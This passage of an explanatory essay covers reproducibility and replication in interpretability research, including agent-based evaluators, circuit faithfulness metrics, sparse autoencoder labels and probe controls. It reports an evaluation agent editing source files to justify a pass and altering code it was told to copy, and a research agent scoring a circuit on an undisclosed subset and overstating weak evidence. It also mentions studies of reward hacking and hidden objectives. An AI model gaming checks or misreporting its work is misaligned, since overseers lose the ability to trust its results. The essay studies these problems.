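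MechEvalAgent consists of several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with separate tasks. One checks whether the conclusions match the recorded results and whether the code carries out the stated plan. Another runs the code block by block. A third starts a fresh session and tries to reproduce the results from the plan and the code, without access to the final report so that it could not copy the expected numbers. Another agent compares the new results with the old ones and accepts a deviation of up to 5 percent. Others test whether the finding holds for another model or new examples. All the verdicts are pass or fail on a fixed checklist, and an item must pass in three separate evaluations.

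Three of the authors judged the same projects as MechEvalAgent with the same checklist, one person per project. The agent agreed with them on more than 80 percent of the verdicts. It found 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 that they had not. When the agent could not run code, agreement fell to about 45 percent on average. The human judges took 2.2 hours per project. On the human-written repositories, they took 3.35 hours each and the agent took about an hour.

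Some of the 51 additional failures may not be errors in the research. One checklist item asks whether a block of code duplicates another, and the agent and the humans agreed on it only 30 to 40 percent of the time, because the agent objected to copied code that the humans accepted. This item is in the reproducibility part of the checklist, so although more than 90 percent of the projects failed at least one item in that part, it doesn't follow that 90 percent of the results could not be reproduced.

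Other failures were clearly serious. In the repository for a paper on erasing concepts from language models, MechEvalAgent found no code for the probes or attacks that the paper reports. Another repository, on how models track the beliefs of characters in a story, contained a notebook that would not open because a bracket was missing.

The most instructive case is from one of the AI agent's own projects, a replication of a paper on how a model completes three-letter acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". The agent identified a circuit, a small set of components that supposedly performs this task, and scored it at 0.66. When MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment, the score was 0.72 in all three evaluations, a deviation of about 9 percent. The cause was a single line of code that scored the circuit on only the first 20 examples. The research agent had not mentioned this, and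 the human judge had not noticed it. MechEvalAgent had followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset.

By the strict definition, this was not a failed reproduction. If MechEvalAgent had run that line as written, it would presumably have got 0.66 again and passed the result. It found the discrepancy because it followed the description where the code differed from it. The higher score shows that the reported number depended on an undisclosed choice of examples, though it might also seem to favor the circuit.

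In early trials, Bai and colleagues caught MechEvalAgent, an agent that checks research, editing the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. They restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes. The agent also sometimes altered code it had been told to copy exactly. A reproduction by an agent should therefore come with a record of what the agent ran.

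A second test on interpretability research comes from *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which presents an AI system that proposes and tests explanations of how models work. To measure how reliably the system carries out experiments, the researchers chose 16 recent interpretability papers and gave it only the claim to be tested. It could not see the paper or its repository, so although the test is called reproduction, the system had to design the experiment and write the code itself.

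Three human experts and two language models scored the attempts on data use, design, execution and analysis. The human experts gave Mechanist between 83 and 92 percent on these four dimensions, roughly 9 to 13 points more than Claude Code on its own and 31 to 38 more than AI Scientist, an earlier automated research system. Some of the difference came from the choice of method. One experiment called for a particular way of finding a steering direction, and Claude Code used a different one.

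These percentages measure the quality of the work, so they do not mean that 83 to 92 percent of the claims held up. A system could earn a high grade for a careful experiment that contradicted the original paper if it explained the discrepancy plausibly. Wang and colleagues also evaluated their own system with their own rubric. The language-model judges ranked Mechanist first too, but by smaller margins.

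### Errors that reproduce

If a rerun gives the printed figures, they very probably came from the released code and data. This rules out typing errors, figures left over from an earlier version, and numbers made up afterwards. It also gives an outsider a known starting point for changing one setting at a time and seeing what happens. But the rerun repeats everything the authors did, including their mistakes.

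The simplest case is a bug in the code. Anyone who reran one of the four faulty attempts described earlier to fit a Jacobian lens to the Olmo model would have got the same plausible but wrong numbers.

Data leakage is harder to see because each line of the code may be correct. A model is normally tested on examples that it did not see in training. Leakage occurs when information about the test examples gets into the training anyway, which makes the test score too high. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), found reports of leakage affecting at least 294 papers in 17 fields. They also examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had claimed that complex machine-learning models far outperform logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected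 the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better. Running the original code again would have confirmed the original claims.

The same thing can happen to a probe. Suppose researchers write 20 sentences that imply a spider or some other animal, make ten paraphrases of each, and randomly assign 80 percent of the 200 results to training and 20 percent to testing. Almost every test sentence will then have a paraphrase in the training set. The probe can score well by recognising the 20 original sentences, without finding a general representation of spiders. Anyone who runs the code with the same seed will get the same score. Removing the leak requires changing the authors' code so that all paraphrases of a sentence go into either the training set or the test set.

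A rerun also doesn't add a control that the authors left out. If they never tested a random direction in place of the "spider" direction, rerunning their scripts won't test one either. Sometimes the authors ran the control but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one of the AI-written projects that Bai and colleagues evaluated, the agent claimed to have found an important circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but its results showed that removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. In another, the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's original performance. A rerun could reproduce both numbers exactly, so catching these errors requires someone to compare the numbers with the conclusions.

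### What checklists and badges certify

Conferences and journals have several ways of encouraging authors to release code or have it checked. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, makes authors complete a checklist about their own work but does not require them to release code. In the 2025 version, authors could answer "no" to the question about open code and data, and reviewers could not reject a paper for that alone unless the code was central to its contribution.

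ACM's badges differ in how much they involve people other than a paper's authors. *Artifact Review and Badging* sets out the criteria, and the table below uses the definitions in force since 2020.

| Badge | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors have put relevant material in a permanent public archive | Whether the material is complete or works |
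| Artifacts Evaluated: Functional | Reviewers found the material documented, consistent, complete and able to run | Whether it gives the printed results; whether the public can obtain it |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Reusable | The same, with documentation and structure good enough for others to build on | The same |
| Results Reproduced | Other people obtained the main results, partly with the authors' material | Whether a shared bug, leak or missing control affects both sets of results |
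| Results Replicated | Other people obtained the main results without the authors' material | Whether the results support the authors' interpretation |

For the available badge, the secartifacts guidelines for security conferences call for a fixed version of the code but set no requirements for functionality, correctness or documentation. Even a higher badge does not guarantee that a package will run on someone else's machine. Muttakin and colleagues show a complaint from a user who met repeated errors in an ICSE 2023 package that had both the available and reusable badges.

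For the two badges that concern results, ACM requires the new results to agree with the original ones within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, and the differences should not change the paper's main claims. Response times depend on the hardware, so reviewers for SIGMOD, a database conference, check whether the overall behaviour matches the conclusions, for instance whether one algorithm is still much faster than another.

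*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* awards a Reproducibility Certification to papers whose main purpose is to reproduce other published work. The certification means that a paper is a good study of someone else's results, not that anyone has reproduced the paper itself.

None of these labels requires the authors to release the model they studied. ACM requires a functional package to be complete, but it exempts proprietary material and asks for substitutes that can demonstrate the analysis. A package with a working lens and an open model to try it on could therefore qualify as functional even if the paper's figures came from a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which outsiders can't run the code on.

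## Independent replication

Somebody has to do part of the work differently to expose a mistake that a rerun would repeat. A replication tests the same claim with newly gathered results. Replications differ in how much the new team changes, and each change can rule out a different explanation of the original result. The table applies this to the spider example, in which swapping "spider" for "ant" inside a model changed its answer from "8" to "6".

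| What changes | In the spider example | What a success makes less likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code | A new team programs the swap from the published description, with the same model and prompts | A bug in the original program | Whether the swap works only on those prompts |
| The prompts | The team writes its own two-step questions | A lucky or selective choice of prompts, or wording that gives the answer away | Whether the result is an accident of one fit of the lens |
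| The random seed | The team fits the lens on a different random sample of text, or studies a copy of the network trained from different starting values | An accident of one fit or one training run | Whether other kinds of model show the effect |
| The model | The team tries the swap on Qwen | A peculiarity of one developer's models | Whether the lens misleads in every model |
| The method | The team finds "spider" with a separately built probe and ablates it | An artefact of the lens | Whether a term such as "workspace" fits what the team found |

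A reimplementation, which changes only the code, is the least independent form of replication. A team that changes everything at once can rule out many alternative explanations in one study if it succeeds, but if it fails, it can't tell which change was responsible. It usually makes sense to start close to the original and change one thing at a time.

### Direct and conceptual replication

In psychology, a direct replication closely repeats the original procedure, while a conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with a different procedure. According to Stefan Schmidt's *Shall We Really Do It Again?* (2009), a direct replication checks whether the original result came from chance, a flaw in the set-up or fraud, and a conceptual replication checks whether the hypothesis behind the result is true.

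In *What Is Replication?* (2020), Brian Nosek and Timothy Errington reject the division between direct and conceptual replication. No two studies are identical, so even a close repetition requires judging which differences should not matter. They call a study a replication if success would raise confidence in the earlier claim and failure would lower it. Many so-called conceptual replications don't meet this condition, because researchers count successes as support but attribute failures to the changed procedure.

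Edouard Machery's *What Is a Replication?* (2020) also argues that the distinction is confused, but for another reason. Researchers treat some components of an experiment, such as its participants or stimuli, as samples from a larger population. A replication draws new samples of these components to test whether the result is reliable. A study that changes something the original held fixed is a new experiment that extends the old one.

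On Machery's account, whether a test on Qwen replicates a finding about Claude depends on the wording of the claim. If the claim is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a workspace, the model is fixed and only the prompts are a sample, so the test on Qwen is an extension. If the claim is that language models have workspaces, Claude and Qwen are both samples from the same population, so the test is a replication. Nosek and Errington would ask whether people who believe the claim agreed beforehand that a failure on Qwen would count against it. Their condition is easier to apply, since it only requires the parties to record their agreement before the experiment. It also prevents them from counting a success as support but dismissing a failure, which Schmidt's category allows.

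### What makes a team independent

A successful replication provides the strongest evidence when the second team's mistakes are unrelated to the first team's. Suppose any implementation of a method has a 10 percent chance of containing an error that produces the claimed effect when there is none. If two teams write their own programs and their errors are unrelated, the chance that such errors mislead both teams is 1 percent. If the second team installs the first team's package instead, the chance is still 10 percent, no matter how many more teams install it.

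Besides a package, two teams may share a fitted lens or a set of automatically written labels, or use the same coding agent to write their programs. If the agent uses the wrong vector for "layer 20", it will probably make the same mistake in both programs.

Reusing the original prompts in a replication carries over any cues in their wording, but choosing new ones after seeing which work introduces selection bias. It is safer to have someone write new prompts from a description of the claim, without access to the model's answers.

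Funding can influence which claims a team tests and whether it publishes a failure. A developer that pays for a replication of its own research would prefer a success, and a competitor might prefer a failure. Readers need to know about these preferences, although they don't show that the result is wrong and they matter less when the raw outputs are public.

How much contact a team should have with the original authors is less clear. Authors can supply details missing from the paper, which may be part of why Raff succeeded far more often when they answered his questions. But authors who see a draft can suggest one adjustment after another until the results agree with theirs. A team can get most of the benefit by asking for comments on its plan before getting any results, and by publishing the authors' response to the finished report separately.

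### Circuits under a different measurement

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined several published circuits with their own code. A circuit is the set of components that supposedly performs a task, and its faithfulness is how closely it matches the full model's performance. To measure faithfulness, researchers overwrite the activations outside the circuit with uninformative values and see how well the model still does the task.

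The circuit that researchers have studied most is one that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 in 2023. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the answer is "Mary". Let d be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Then

faithfulness = 100 × d(circuit only) / d(full model)

A value of 100 percent means that the circuit favours "Mary" as strongly as the full model does, and a negative value means that it favours "John". Wang and colleagues obtained 87 percent.

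Miller and colleagues varied the choices behind this number. Wang's team had described the circuit as a set of connections between components but had tested it by overwriting whole components. When Miller and colleagues overwrote connections instead, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 percent. This worried them because that test best matches the original hypothesis. Wang's team had used average activations over sentences with three unrelated names as the uninformative replacement values. Using values from a single such sentence lowered the scores, as did overwriting at every token position. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero.

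The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after computing percentages. In an invented example with two prompts, the full model's d is 4 and 1, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging d first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 percent. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Wang's team had averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores on the real data as well. Scores for single prompts varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can match the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

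Two other circuits were similarly sensitive. One completes the documentation of Python functions. Its score fell when Miller and colleagues overwrote activations at all token positions except those its discoverers had named, which suggests that the network also does relevant computation at other positions. The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy varied greatly with the source of the replacement values, because values from a sentence about another athlete introduce evidence for a wrong sport. Miller and colleagues note that this does not refute the original study, which only tried to find where the recall happens.

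The circuits may still be real, but "87 percent faithful" describes the circuit together with one way of measuring it. Replacing activations with averages, or with values from similar sentences, preserves whatever the sentences share, such as the information that a name should come next. Replacing them with zeros deletes that too, so a circuit has to do more to pass the test. Researchers should therefore use different tests to study how GPT-2 picks the right name and why it outputs a name at all.

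Rerunning Wang's code would have returned 87 percent and revealed none of this. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure, a difference that is easy to overlook until someone has to program all the options. They also noticed a weakness in an earlier team's code for comparing automatic methods of finding circuits. Two of the methods rate components rather than connections, and the code converted their ratings by including every connection between two important components. Such a connection may itself be unimportant, so these methods might have been unable to rank the connections correctly. Anyone who used that code to compare the methods on new networks would have put these two at the same disadvantage. Miller and colleagues did have some contact with the people whose work they questioned, and they thank Arthur Conmy, the first author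 of that earlier study, for helping them understand and reproduce it.

### Sparse autoencoders on another model

Miller and colleagues could study the same networks as the original researchers, but Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) could not, because the claims they wanted to test in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* were about Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model. The claims came from a 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Templeton and colleagues reported that many features are interpretable, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and that turning a feature up or down steers the model's output accordingly.

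Ronge and colleagues used the open model Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of autoencoders called Llama Scope, with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. A language model had labelled the features after reading texts that activate them.

The basic results held. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly when a sentence was more closely related to coffee. The unmodified model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but completed it with coffee when the feature was turned up. More abstract features, such as one for regret and sadness, also behaved as their labels suggested.

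The labels were much less reliable in other cases. A feature labelled "references to coffee" in a late layer responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket". A feature supposedly about climate change was active on over 96 percent of all tokens. Five features in one layer had labels about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label. The features did not respond most strongly to the terms chosen for their own labels, so the labels could not be used to tell them apart.

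Steering was also imprecise. Turning a tennis feature up slightly changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at twice that strength. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced text about coffee at strength 5 but about tea at 6.

These failures are good evidence against the assumption that a label tells you what a feature does. They don't show how often labels are wrong, because Ronge and colleagues present examples and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if anyone wants to rely on the method for safety. Some examples are weaker than others because the study used only one random seed, and a small disturbance to a model that samples its words might turn baseball into soccer whatever the feature represents. Testing several seeds and a random direction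 of the same size would have helped to settle this.

The autoencoders differed as well as the models. Anthropic's largest had about 34 million features for a single layer, so a label that is too coarse in Llama Scope might correspond to several more specific features in Claude. The steering strengths are not comparable either, since Templeton and colleagues set a feature to a multiple of its maximum activation, while Ronge and colleagues multiplied the feature's vector by a coefficient. The same coefficient can also produce pushes of different sizes, because vector lengths vary. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports lengths from 0.87 to 2.14 for the features it examined in another Llama Scope autoencoder, whereas the vectors in Gemma Scope, a similar collection for Google's Gemma models, all have length 1. A push of size 10 therefore requires a coefficient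 of 10 in Gemma Scope, but anything from 4.7 to 11.5 in Llama Scope. A team that copies a coefficient from Llama Scope to Gemma Scope may apply less than half the intended push.

Other researchers attribute much of the trouble to how people select and label features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that match the model's input from features that affect its output. On Gemma 2 models, the output features were much better for steering, and features that only matched the input did little even when they looked relevant. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that with a different labelling method, steering with sparse autoencoders performed about as well as LoRA, a common way of retraining a model by adjusting a small number of extra parameters. The failures that Ronge and colleagues found may therefore be due more to labels based on input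 than to the features themselves. Ronge and colleagues similarly conclude that researchers should pay more attention to what a feature does to the output.

### When the original model is closed

Ronge and colleagues assumed that different models develop similar features if they have similar tasks, data and architectures. Outsiders who test a claim about a closed model always need some assumption of this kind. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what could justify it, and begins with what it would mean for two networks to have the "same" mechanism. He proposes five axes along which they might correspond:

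- Function: some component in each network does the same job.
- Position: the components are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested two of these, development and position, on a very simple mechanism. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and some attend mainly to the token immediately before the current one. He looked for such heads in Pythia, a family of open models, using four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and nine random seeds for each size, all trained on the same data. At 16 points in each network's training, he ran it on sentences from English stories and measured the average share of attention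 each head gave to the preceding token.

In all four sizes, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to every seed and size accounted for 95 percent of the variation. Larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and more sharply. The heads' position in the network varied much more, especially between sizes. A claim about when the heads emerge would therefore have transferred between Pythia models better than a claim about which layer they are in. As Trott says, an attention pattern alone doesn't prove that a head performs the function in question. These models were also far more alike than Claude and Llama are, and attending to the previous token so obviously helps predict text that most networks could be expected to learn it.

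Outsiders can compare a closed model with an open one by function, and by relative depth if the original paper reports it. Comparing development requires snapshots from training, and comparing configuration requires the weights or activations of both models. If an open model performs the same function at the same relative depth, and the mechanism depends on its neighbours in the way the paper describes, that is much stronger evidence for the original claim than similar output is.

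The strength of the evidence also depends on how general the effect would be. For illustration, suppose an effect would appear in Llama 60 percent of the time if the claim about Claude is true, and 20 percent of the time if it is false. A success on Llama then triples the odds that the claim about Claude is true, while a failure only halves them. If the claim is about language models in general, a failure on Llama in a good test is a counterexample. Authors who respond by limiting the claim to their own model have changed the claim.

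Developers can reduce the problem by building an open counterpart. Anthropic announced on its *Alignment Science Blog* an open-source replication of a model it had trained for an "auditing game", in which investigators look for a hidden objective. Outsiders can now study such a model directly, but the replication is not independent, because the same company built both versions.

Outsiders sometimes build their own version of a company's experiment. Anthropic had reported that models which learned to cheat on tasks during its production training also became misaligned in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, looked for the same effect outside that setting in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and got inconsistent results. They released their code and some of their models, so others can investigate the inconsistency.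 But nobody outside Anthropic can start from the original training and change one thing at a time until the effect disappears.

### When a replication fails

An unsuccessful replication may mean that the claim is false or that the replicator made a mistake. The sociologist Harry Collins described this problem in *Changing Order* (1985), using the physicist Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. A good detector finds gravitational waves if there are any to find, but the physicists disagreed about whether there were any. Weber could therefore answer that the other detectors weren't good enough. Collins called this circularity the experimenters' regress.

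Replications also fail with language models, though replicators are often the first to suspect their own work. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a post on a personal blog, describes an attempt to repeat the finding that a model trained to write insecure code also becomes harmful in unrelated conversations. The blogger's model answered everything with code. When asked how to make a quick buck, it wrote a web application. A grading program scored many such answers as misaligned because the code was insecure, and most of the effect disappeared once the blogger removed them. He suspects his set-up, which compressed the model's weights to four bits each to save memory, while the original study trained open models at higher precision. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure to replicate models' detection of injected concepts, which could also be due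 to the model or the test.

A positive control can help show whether a replication failed because the claim is false or because the set-up is broken. The replicator runs the same set-up on a case where the effect is known to occur. If it detects the effect there, a later failure is stronger evidence against the claim. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50 percent chance of being true and thinks the replicator's set-up is equally likely to work or be broken. A working set-up would detect a real effect 95 percent of the time, a broken one never would, and both have a 5 percent chance of a false success if the effect isn't real. A failure then lowers the reader's confidence in the claim only from 50 percent to 36 percent. If a positive control has already shown that the set-up works, the same failure lowers it to 5 percent.

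The blogger could have started with an open model at the precision used in the original study. If the effect had appeared, he could then have compressed the weights and changed nothing else. Ronge and colleagues had the coffee feature as a positive control. It behaved as expected, including when steered in both directions, so their later failures are unlikely to come from a program that reads or changes the wrong activations. The control couldn't show that the other features' labels were right.

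As a positive control, Weber's critics also sent electrical pulses of known energy into the detectors. Collins pointed out that this helps only if the pulses are sufficiently like gravitational waves. A control in a language model can have the same weakness, because a method that detects a strong direction planted by the experimenter may still miss a fainter one that the network produces on its own. The control should therefore resemble the claimed effect in strength as well as in kind. Collins thought that scientists end these disputes partly by social means. The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin disagreed, arguing that calibration and other checks gave physicists good reasons to reject Weber's result. On either view, a failed replication without any control settles very little.

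### Why replications are few

A careful replication can take as long as original research, and it usually brings less credit. Miller and colleagues produced a software library that runs much faster than the earlier code, but most replicators produce only a report. In *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, Zephaniah Roe writes that computing time alone can cost thousands of dollars even for a minimal replication. He therefore doubts that volunteers or bounties would be enough and proposes a paid team.

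Existing replications can also be hard to find. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that criticisms and failed attempts are scattered over forum posts, chat servers and private messages. As an example of the problems this can cause, it cites two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a small network computes the operations of mathematical groups. Readers could not decide between them until a third paper found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results incomparable.

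Lan and colleagues propose "continuous reviewing", in which a public platform would collect replications, negative results and comments on a paper for as long as people contribute them. Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that if an experiment later failed, readers could see which other claims were in doubt. The proposal helps more with scattered results than with pay. Someone would still have to do the experiments, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would need active participation. They also warn against treating the guidelines as a definitive checklist, since a study can pass every item and still be wrong.

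Roe's proposal led to Second Look Research, which ran a fellowship at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Lab in the summer of 2026 to replicate AI safety papers that other work depends on. According to *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the team implements a paper from scratch, exactly as written, and then looks for weaknesses, such as a badly implemented baseline or an effect that occurs in only one model. If the results don't match, the team contacts the authors, and if they still disagree, it publishes their comment with its report. Roe considers a replication just as open to doubt as the original paper, and he expects most replications to find that everything works apart from a minor issue or two.

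Some readers doubted that the proposal was needed. One suggested that important findings attract scrutiny anyway, and another that AI companies probably replicate useful results internally. Roe replied that checks inside a company don't help anyone outside it, and that it is better to find an error before other research builds on it. One of his criteria for choosing papers is that they seem unlikely to replicate or generalise. That is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it means the share of the team's replications that fail will overstate how often papers in the field are wrong.

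## Tests that a claim about an internal state should pass

Researchers can replicate a result many times without knowing what it means. If five teams use a lens to find "spider" in the activations of five models, the reading is reliable. But an untrained network might give the same reading, or the models might never use what the lens finds. Each test below addresses an alternative explanation that the earlier tests leave open.

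| Test | What has to be true | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable above a control | A probe or lens recovers the content better than it would if the network had not computed it | Accuracy, minus accuracy on a randomised network or on random labels |
| Used | Changing the content changes the model's behaviour to match | Share of trials in which the answer changes to the predicted one |
| Specific | A random change of the same size does not have the same effect | The same share, minus the share for random directions of equal length |
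| Better than rival explanations | The rivals predict a result that does not occur | An experiment for which the explanations make different predictions |
| Stable | The effect recurs with other prompts, random seeds and models | Share of cases in which it recurs, and how much its size varies |
| Capable of being wrong | The state is sometimes mistaken, and the model then errs to match | Share of the model's ordinary errors that match the decoded content |

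### Decodable above a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. They then ran a standard analysis, which tests separately whether the signal in each small volume of the brain is related to the photographs. Some volumes were statistically significant because the analysis ran a great many tests without correcting for their number.

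When researchers test many directions in a network, most of the relations they find can be false. Suppose they test 1,000 directions for a relation to some concept, and only 10 have one. If the test detects 80 percent of real relations, it will find about 8 of the 10. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 50 of the other 990 will pass by chance, so about 50 of the 58 "concept directions" will be false. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to 0.00005 and the expected number of false discoveries from about 50 to about 0.05, but the researchers will need more data to detect all the real relations.

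To produce a false positive like the dead salmon's, the 2025 paper replaced the trained weights of BERT, an older language model, with random ones. It then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and tested the main patterns of variation in each layer. Several correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, but the correlations were weak and would probably not have remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

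A correction does not help when a probe really can read the information from a random network. Random layers still give different words different activations, so a probe can learn that the activation for "awful" goes with bad reviews. The probe's accuracy can be well above chance even though the network does little more than distinguish words from each other.

The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with many randomised copies instead of with guessing. If B is the number of copies, then

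p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

Twenty copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05. With 100 copies, the researchers tried three kinds of probe:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.
- For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the random copies.
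- For the latitude and longitude of places, the researchers used a small Pythia model and randomised everything except the embeddings, the vectors with which the model represents each token at the start. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location. After the random layers, a probe could still account for about 38 percent. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than that, so training had added something, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

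A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, but the probe's accuracy on that layer is not evidence that the network computed it.

A flexible probe can also mislead by memorising its training examples. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a large probe scores 97 percent on the real task and 92 percent on the control task, giving it a selectivity of 5 points. A smaller probe that scores 95 and 70 percent has a selectivity of 25 points, and is much better evidence about the network despite its lower accuracy.

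*Conditional probing* (2021) offers a third kind of control, which measures how much usable information a layer adds to a baseline. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) introduced Probe-Ably, a public software package for such checks, so a missing control is seldom due to a lack of tools.

### Used, and specific

A decoding test can find information that the model doesn't rely on. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) gave an open Qwen model problems of the form (a ± b) × c and found a direction in its activations that clearly separated additions from subtractions. He then pushed the activations towards the other operation while the model wrote its answer. If the model had relied on this direction, it should sometimes have added when told to subtract, or subtracted when told to add. In two sets of 32 trials, it never gave the answer for the other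 operation.

Zero successes in 32 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 percent, well below the 30 percent Quirke specified in advance as his reference effect. He got the same result with problems of the form (a ± b) + c. In the multiplication problems, one of the two pushes barely affected the output, which makes that half of the result weaker. The model may also store the operation in some other way that this intervention missed.

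When an intervention does have an effect, the size of that effect should be compared with the effect of random interventions, because any large enough change to the activations will disrupt a model. Quirke trained a small transformer to add and subtract and found a direction that could switch it from one operation to the other. Pushing the activations along this direction raised the share of answers for the other operation from 4 to 94 percent, but the most effective random push of the same length raised it to 33 percent. A researcher who found a direction that reached 33 percent and hadn't tried random ones might have reported a discovery. The supposed circuit for unanswerable questions in Bai and colleagues' evaluation fails this test, because removing random components had a larger effect.

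Random directions are a minimal control. A network has thousands of dimensions, and a random direction may miss everything that matters to the task, so almost any meaningful direction could outperform it. To show that a direction represents "spider" in particular, researchers also need to compare it with directions for other animals.

### Better than rival explanations

Quirke's main experiments show how much a more closely matched control can change the conclusion. He studied attention heads in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five kinds of simple task, such as arithmetic and working out dates. He first looked for heads that the model needed much more for one kind of task than for the others. He then checked whether a probe could identify the task from their activations, and whether restoring a head's original activation reversed the effect of removing it. Researchers often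 treat these results together as enough evidence to say what a head does.

Qwen's heads for calculating with clock times seemed to be a strong case. Removing the five selected heads made the right answer about 6.5 times less probable, compared with at most 1.6 times for any other kind of task. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. This head might therefore carry the instruction to add or subtract.

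If the head carries the requested operation, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Doing this made the addition answer about 3.4 times as probable. But when Quirke took activations from prompts that requested the same operation as the target, the answer to the source prompt became about 3.8 times as probable, even though there was no different operation to transfer. The head was therefore moving something more general about the prompt, and the first result alone would have been misleading.

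All eight of the heads and sets of heads in Quirke's summary that had passed the first three checks failed to transfer a computation. However, he ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and it may not be sensitive enough. The heads had to override an explicit instruction, and his positive control, a direction already known to be able to carry a task, couldn't do that either. It raised Qwen's success rate from 27 to 80 percent when the prompt left the task open, but it never overrode a prompt that requested the opposite. Quirke therefore claims only that heads can pass the first three checks and still fail to transfer a computation, not that these models have no transferable state.

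Sometimes two explanations fit the same examples because none of the examples distinguishes between them. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model that learned from texts in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine article in Spanish. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model is biased, or to men, in which case it is only marking gender. Settling the question requires an example from outside those texts, such as a sentence about a woman who is a doctor.

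### Two pathways to one answer

More varied examples do not always help, because a network can compute the same thing in more than one way at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with the problem of identifying which nodes are responsible for a minimal network's output. The network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1.

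In the usual test of faithfulness, with zeros as the replacement values, the circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both all pass perfectly. A preference for small circuits rules out the circuit with both but gives no reason to choose between the other two, which are exactly alike. Ablating single nodes is no better, because removing either node changes nothing while the other still works, so one might conclude that neither matters.

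A different intervention shows which explanation is correct. If an experimenter sets A to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1, but the explanation with only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 refutes the explanation with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result.

In statistics, an explanation is identifiable if the available evidence could single it out. The paper argues that many popular questions about neural networks fail this condition, and that this is a deeper problem than the lack of a correction for many tests. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify which questions about the network they want to answer (μ, a probability distribution over questions), which explanations they will consider (the set E), and how they measure a wrong prediction (D). The error of an explanation e is then

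L(e) = the average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

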